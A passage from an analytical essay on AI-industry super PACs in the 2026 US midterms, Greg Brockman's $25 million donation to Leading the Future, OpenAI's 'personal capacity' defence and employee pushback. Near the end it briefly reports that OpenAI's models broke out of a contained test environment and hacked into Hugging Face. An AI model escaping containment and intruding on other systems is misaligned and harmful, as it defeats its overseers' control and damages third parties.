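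Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which would decide control of Congress. Bot Mutiny adds that LTF had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October while reporting $34 million in cash across its network. LTF ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED figures that Stan relays, and it finished with just over $20 million unspent.

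Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". There was plenty of hostility, and Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears about the growth of AI. But LTF had always said it was building for the long term, so it may have been saving money for 2028, or it may have had both reasons.

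In the general election, LTF spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts the network's spending on her at $4.8 million, and other counts range from $3.2 million to $4.5 million. Rouhandeh found that pro-AI groups had given her more than three times as much support as they gave any other candidate in the country. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

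Analysts disagree about how many competitive races LTF entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Gage adds two House Republicans who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, although LTF spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary. Gage says LTF lost every competitive race it entered, but also lists a win outside its safe seats, by Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz. Public First had supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer, so LTF beat its rival at least once in November.

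Public First's results followed party lines almost exactly. All four Democrats Gage names won, including Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado after Public First spent $600,000 against the incumbent. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First had put $263,000 into his primary, but Fairshake spent $13.5 million attacking his general election opponent, so Public First can't claim much credit. Public First also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he lost in November in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

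The obvious explanation is the national swing. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so money tended to look well spent if it had backed Democrats and wasted if it had backed Republicans. About half of LTF's spending had supported Republicans. According to Rouhandeh, the groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

The same swing makes the records of two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, look better. Both spent against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage credits them with defeating 11 of 11 targets, but warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The count includes Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a California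 Democrat, whose defeat is harder to attribute to the wave.

### Whether the threat worked

LTF relied mainly on deterrence, which win rates don't measure. Deterrence is hard to observe because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear of a super PAC has good reason to give a different explanation.

The observable evidence mostly points the other way. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned for the state Senate by attacking AI super PACs, won, and told Axios that he would keep working on AI policy. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, and LTF spent nothing against him. LTF attacked only Bores in the whole cycle, despite having money to spare, which makes its threat less frightening.

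Candidates also talked about the industry much more than frightened politicians would. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This is weaker evidence about the laws LTF cares most about, since a candidate can oppose a local data centre without wanting safety rules for frontier models.

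Bores thinks LTF itself helped make AI a campaign issue. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is hard to dispute in his own race. Nationally, data centres and fears about jobs would have drawn attention without any super PAC. Carson told CNBC that concern about powerful new models had helped bring AI legislation forward, though he would have liked to credit the political fight.

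Hashim concludes that AI mattered but didn't decide most votes outside some local contests, and two polls fit that conclusion. When a New York Times/Siena poll cited by Hashim and colleagues asked voters to name their most important issue unprompted, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. But 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote in an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, that asked about AI directly. A voter who cared most about the cost of living could easily still call AI a major factor.

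Ohio's Senate race also weakened the case for the Fairshake model. After Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 he ran for Ohio's other seat and won, although crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop him. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, calls election night an enormous loss for the industry, and White argues that lawmakers now have less reason to fear the industry.

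Brown's win doesn't prove that the money had no effect, since 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. But he had been the most famous example of crypto money ending a political career, and he is now back in the Senate.

Fairshake could point to a law on stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency) that Congress passed after the 2024 campaign. LTF had no comparable result. By July 2026, Republicans had tried and failed several times to pass federal preemption.

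Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Brockman's colleague, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, reported the remark on 5 October, a month before LTF's defeat in South Carolina, so Altman was judging the primaries and the public mood. By then LTF had a high win rate, and Bores had lost. Altman called the effort a failure anyway, which suggests that he cared more about its effect on policy or the industry's reputation than about winning races.

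LTF gave a different account after the election. In a statement quoted by Gage, it said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Carson said of Public First, "We showed our might." Neither remark is much evidence of what the money achieved. WIRED judged that LTF had not really affected the midterms.

Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less and thinks a strong federal law could pass in early 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it, and the new majority may not agree on what it should contain. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that pressure to act will divide Democrats, who won with little consensus on AI. LTF could still find allies among them, and it has more than $20 million left.

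## Brockman's reasons for giving, the criticism, and his decision to stop

Brockman explained his giving in a post on X on New Year's Eve 2025 and in an interview with WIRED in February 2026. In the post he wrote that he and Anna had begun making political contributions that year, in support of policies that "advance American innovation". The government had to work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs", he wrote, so that the country would develop AI responsibly and stay competitive, as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026). In the interview he tied the money to OpenAI's purpose. Taken together, his argument runs roughly like this:

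1. Making AI that benefits everyone is a mission larger than any company, including OpenAI.
2. The American public has turned against AI.
3. Politicians who support AI anyway are taking a risk and need help.
4. Paying to help them therefore serves the mission.

### Whether the argument holds

Hardly anyone objects to OpenAI's mission, but people who share it can still disagree about which laws serve it. The company's 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which Alex Bores could endorse as easily as Brockman. Brockman's own emphasis has changed over the years. *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor* contrasts his New Year's Eve call for a "growth-focused mindset" with a 2019 blog post he co-wrote. The post argued that powerful systems are hard to change after deployment and that people should deal with the safety and policy risks of advanced AI before anyone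 builds it. This is close to the reasoning behind the RAISE Act.

Polls partly support his claim about public opinion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* cites a Pew poll from September 2025 in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI. But people who think AI is risky may still want it, with stricter rules. If worry about safety turned people against AI, safety laws might win some of them back, and defeating the legislators who wrote them could make AI even less popular.

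Critics also say that Brockman's gifts damaged the public opinion he was trying to repair. The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott held his gift to MAGA Inc. against OpenAI. The gifts can't explain the Pew results, because Pew published them the same month the Brockmans paid LTF. But the gifts gave people who already disliked AI a specific reason to dislike OpenAI. Nobody knows how much they changed opinion of AI in general, and anger about data centres probably mattered far more.

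LTF's spending fits poorly with the claim that friendly politicians need help. Many of its candidates were in safe seats, and its attacks on Bores helped no pro-AI politician in any obvious way. By the autumn, its support could also hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, described any link to LTF as "almost poisonous" to candidates and reported that about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had urged party leaders to reject its money.

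The main weakness in Brockman's argument is that he assumes, without arguing for it, that lighter rules make AI more likely to benefit everyone. His gift serves the mission only if that is true. He talks about politicians who support AI, but LTF chooses candidates by their views on regulating it. Many people who want strict rules also want AI to succeed, including some who work for Brockman.

An editor's note in The Information described the couple's donations as mostly "an opportunistic bid to win favor" with President Trump by a man who had never held strong political beliefs. This explanation fits the gift to MAGA Inc. better than the gift to LTF, which also supported Democrats. But the two gifts were not entirely unrelated, since Fortune (2025) reported at LTF's launch that it would align with the approach of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

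### The charge of inconsistency

The most common criticism is that OpenAI says it supports safety rules while its president funds opposition to the people who write them. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" and proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models. In its 1 June 2026 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI said it supported "thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful AI systems, strong safety standards". By then the LTF network had spent months attacking the sponsor of New York's safety law.

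Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project argues instead that OpenAI itself opposes the strongest safety laws, which makes the company and LTF "two sides of the same coin". On her account, OpenAI is consistent and its public support for regulation is insincere. The company's conduct in 2025 gives her argument some support. It lobbied against California's SB 53 and, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, fought state regulation and sent subpoenas to critics. Her argument is weaker for the second half of 2026, when OpenAI backed two bipartisan federal bills that would require AI companies to undergo independent audits.

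Brockman, OpenAI and LTF have offered three replies. LTF says that it wants national rules and so doesn't oppose regulation. This answers the critics who accuse it of wanting no rules at all. It doesn't answer the more specific charge, because a group can want a federal law and still spend millions to defeat a man who wrote a state law.

Brockman has also suggested that donors need not endorse everything a group does with their money. He said in a May 2026 interview that he didn't agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). This is a fair point about donors in general, and the timing supports him a little, because he paid in September 2025, two months before LTF named Bores as a target. But LTF had announced at its launch that it would oppose politicians who backed rules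 it disliked, so Brockman knew it planned to attack someone like Bores, though he may not have known whom.

The reply that OpenAI relies on most is that Brockman gave "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company".

### What "personal capacity" covers

That phrase could mean that OpenAI didn't pay, doesn't direct LTF, had no part in founding it, or wasn't meant to benefit from the gift, and the evidence is different for each of these claims.

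OpenAI has a good case that it did not fund LTF. LTF's filing lists Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors, and the company says it has never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. LTF's spokesman Jesse Hunt told Transformer that none of the network's groups had ever received money from OpenAI. There is also no sign that OpenAI's leaders were giving as a group. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* found that Altman's largest political gifts in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600.

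Nathan Leamer, who runs LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, described the funding differently. He wrote to Transformer on 3 May that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Outsiders can't check this because the nonprofit doesn't name its donors. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Leamer was probably using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would make both statements roughly true, since LTF passes money to the nonprofit and the Brockmans supplied a third of LTF's money. Even so, his wording is awkward for OpenAI, which considers the distinction between itself and Brockman very important.

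Leamer's messages also bear on who directs the network. He wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Hunt said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. Both accounts can be true, because a donor can have a say without making the final decision. No published document shows OpenAI or Brockman giving LTF an instruction.

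OpenAI's statement went further, saying the company had no "visibility into" LTF's operations. That is hard to accept if the company includes its president. A donor who has given $25 million and pledged another $25 million can normally find out what the group is doing, and Brockman knew enough about LTF's spending to disagree with some of it. His role at OpenAI has since grown, and by August 2026 he was running its day-to-day operations, according to Parekh (2026) in *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*.

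#### The Illinois bills

The best circumstantial evidence of influence comes from Illinois, where both OpenAI and LTF's nonprofit changed course within a few weeks. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model killed or seriously injured 50 or more people, or caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

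After OpenAI employees objected to the company's position, it stopped supporting SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 requires large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028, a requirement that California's and New York's laws lack. Without an audit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company followed its own safety plan. The bill also requires these developers to let staff report problems anonymously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

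Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did. This brought the nonprofit closer to OpenAI's position and further from a16z's, although a16z and its founders had given LTF twice as much as the Brockmans had. Another group backed by a16z, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. LTF endorsed the RAISE Act in the same period.

The sequence may suggest that OpenAI was directing LTF, but LTF more likely noticed where one of its main donors' companies was heading and tried to keep both sets of donors happy. SB 315 had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, so opposing it would have achieved nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the House vote was unanimous. The nonprofit also criticised the bill's audits, saying they could become "politicized or ineffective".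 If OpenAI had been giving the orders, the nonprofit is unlikely to have criticised the most important part of a bill that OpenAI had endorsed.

#### Lehane's role and OpenAI's interest

OpenAI's account is weakest on how LTF began. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told WIRED he had helped set up LTF. Transformer reported that he was among those who advised on creating the super PACs and the nonprofit, and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when asked, though that does not confirm it. OpenAI says Lehane "was consulted" while others were setting up LTF and has no involvement now.

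The Tech Oversight Project calls LTF Lehane's "brainchild", which goes further than the evidence. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, quotes the Wall Street Journal's more modest description of his part in "initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly policies. Even that contradicts an OpenAI spokesperson's claim in May that the company had provided no funding "or any support" to LTF. The 1 June statement does not mention Lehane, but it does say that employees may advise political organisations in their personal capacities. Because Lehane runs OpenAI's political work, it is difficult to see how he could advise a new AI super PAC purely as a private citizen.

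OpenAI also stood to benefit from lighter rules, which would lower its costs, and it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese financial news report, noted that the fight over regulation could affect the company's compliance costs and valuation. This explains why outsiders were unconvinced by the distinction between Brockman's personal giving and OpenAI's interests. But it doesn't prove that he gave for OpenAI's sake, since Google, Meta and every other large developer would have gained from the same rules without paying for them. In *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which studies corporate political spending, said that boards should consider the reputational risk when executives' personal giving overlaps with the company's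 business.

"Personal capacity" is therefore accurate in that the money was Brockman's own, and no published evidence shows that OpenAI runs LTF. But the phrase is misleading about LTF's origins, because OpenAI's chief political strategist took part in creating it.

### Dissent among OpenAI's staff

Some OpenAI employees were among those least satisfied with the company's explanation. In May 2026 employees pressed Lehane about LTF in a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense. They wanted the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and they were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's own policy positions. On 28 May Brockman said publicly that the money had come from him and his wife. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its statement four days later, after Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had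 previewed it for staff.

The statement said that no outside political group represented OpenAI's views and that groups working on AI policy should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning campaigns that pose as grassroots movements. Build American AI made its admission about the anonymous X accounts days later.

Several employees publicly welcomed the statement and also gave their opinions of LTF. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF" and that people "may still rightly be skeptical". Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, noted that OpenAI's staff could now show the statement to congressional aides who assumed that LTF spoke for the company.

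In July, WIRED reported that current employees had donated to Guardrails Alliance, which was founded partly to counter LTF. Fearn put the total at more than $215,000 from seven people. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Wolfe gave $5,000 each.

Cerón Uribe had spent four years at OpenAI working on ways to limit AI's harms to society, and he feared that the research would be wasted if it didn't lead to rules that bind companies. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and $28,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. His claim that Brockman and others had funded LTF "to keep AI unregulated" goes further than the evidence supports, because the group says it wants federal rules.

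The seven employees' donations mattered to Guardrails Alliance, which had reported only about $742,000 in receipts by the end of June, though they were tiny next to Brockman's and came from a very small part of OpenAI's workforce. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, a total that includes Cerón Uribe's gifts. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, thought it was to OpenAI's credit that its employees evidently felt free to oppose their leaders in public.

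LTF's other main donor, a16z, also faced criticism. In the New York Times, former a16z partner John O'Farrell accused his old colleagues of using LTF to intimidate politicians. WIRED reported that Guardrails Alliance was about to disclose him as one of its donors.

### The second $25 million

About ten days after the June statement, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on the company and had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". This became public only when the New York Times published the message on 30 September. LTF and a representative of the Brockmans declined to comment.

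Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal, and Lovely's headline says that employees "forced" it. The dates suggest that this is a little too simple. According to Stan, LTF had told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, so the payment was already more than a month late when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have begun to hesitate earlier, perhaps because of the boycott, or he may only have been slow to pay. The employees' complaints, which he gave as his reason, probably led him to decide against making the overdue payment.

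That reason also weakens the claim that the gift was a private matter. Brockman decided against a personal donation because of its effect on his company, and his critics had been making much the same connection between the two.

The message doesn't show that he had changed his mind about regulation. He didn't write that LTF was wrong about state laws or that it should have left Bores alone. "Turn the ship" could mean changing LTF's policies, or only repairing its reputation, and "at this time" leaves room for another gift later. LTF kept the $25 million he had already given and went on spending until November.

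His later remarks are better evidence of a change. In July he told Shontell (2026), in *What it’s like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a "quite good" idea for an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brockman had an obvious reason to sound open to oversight, because OpenAI had disclosed that same week that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the autumn he and five other technology executives signed an AI safety agreement with President Trump that included a promise to accept independent audits, according to 鉅亨網.

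These positions go well beyond the "growth-focused mindset" of his New Year's Eve post. But in the July interview he argued for oversight partly because, without clear rules, "a vacuum slows everyone down". LTF makes nearly the same complaint about the patchwork of state laws, and a single national body is one way to get the uniform rules it asks for. So Brockman could support Hassabis's proposal without abandoning any of the views that led him to fund LTF.
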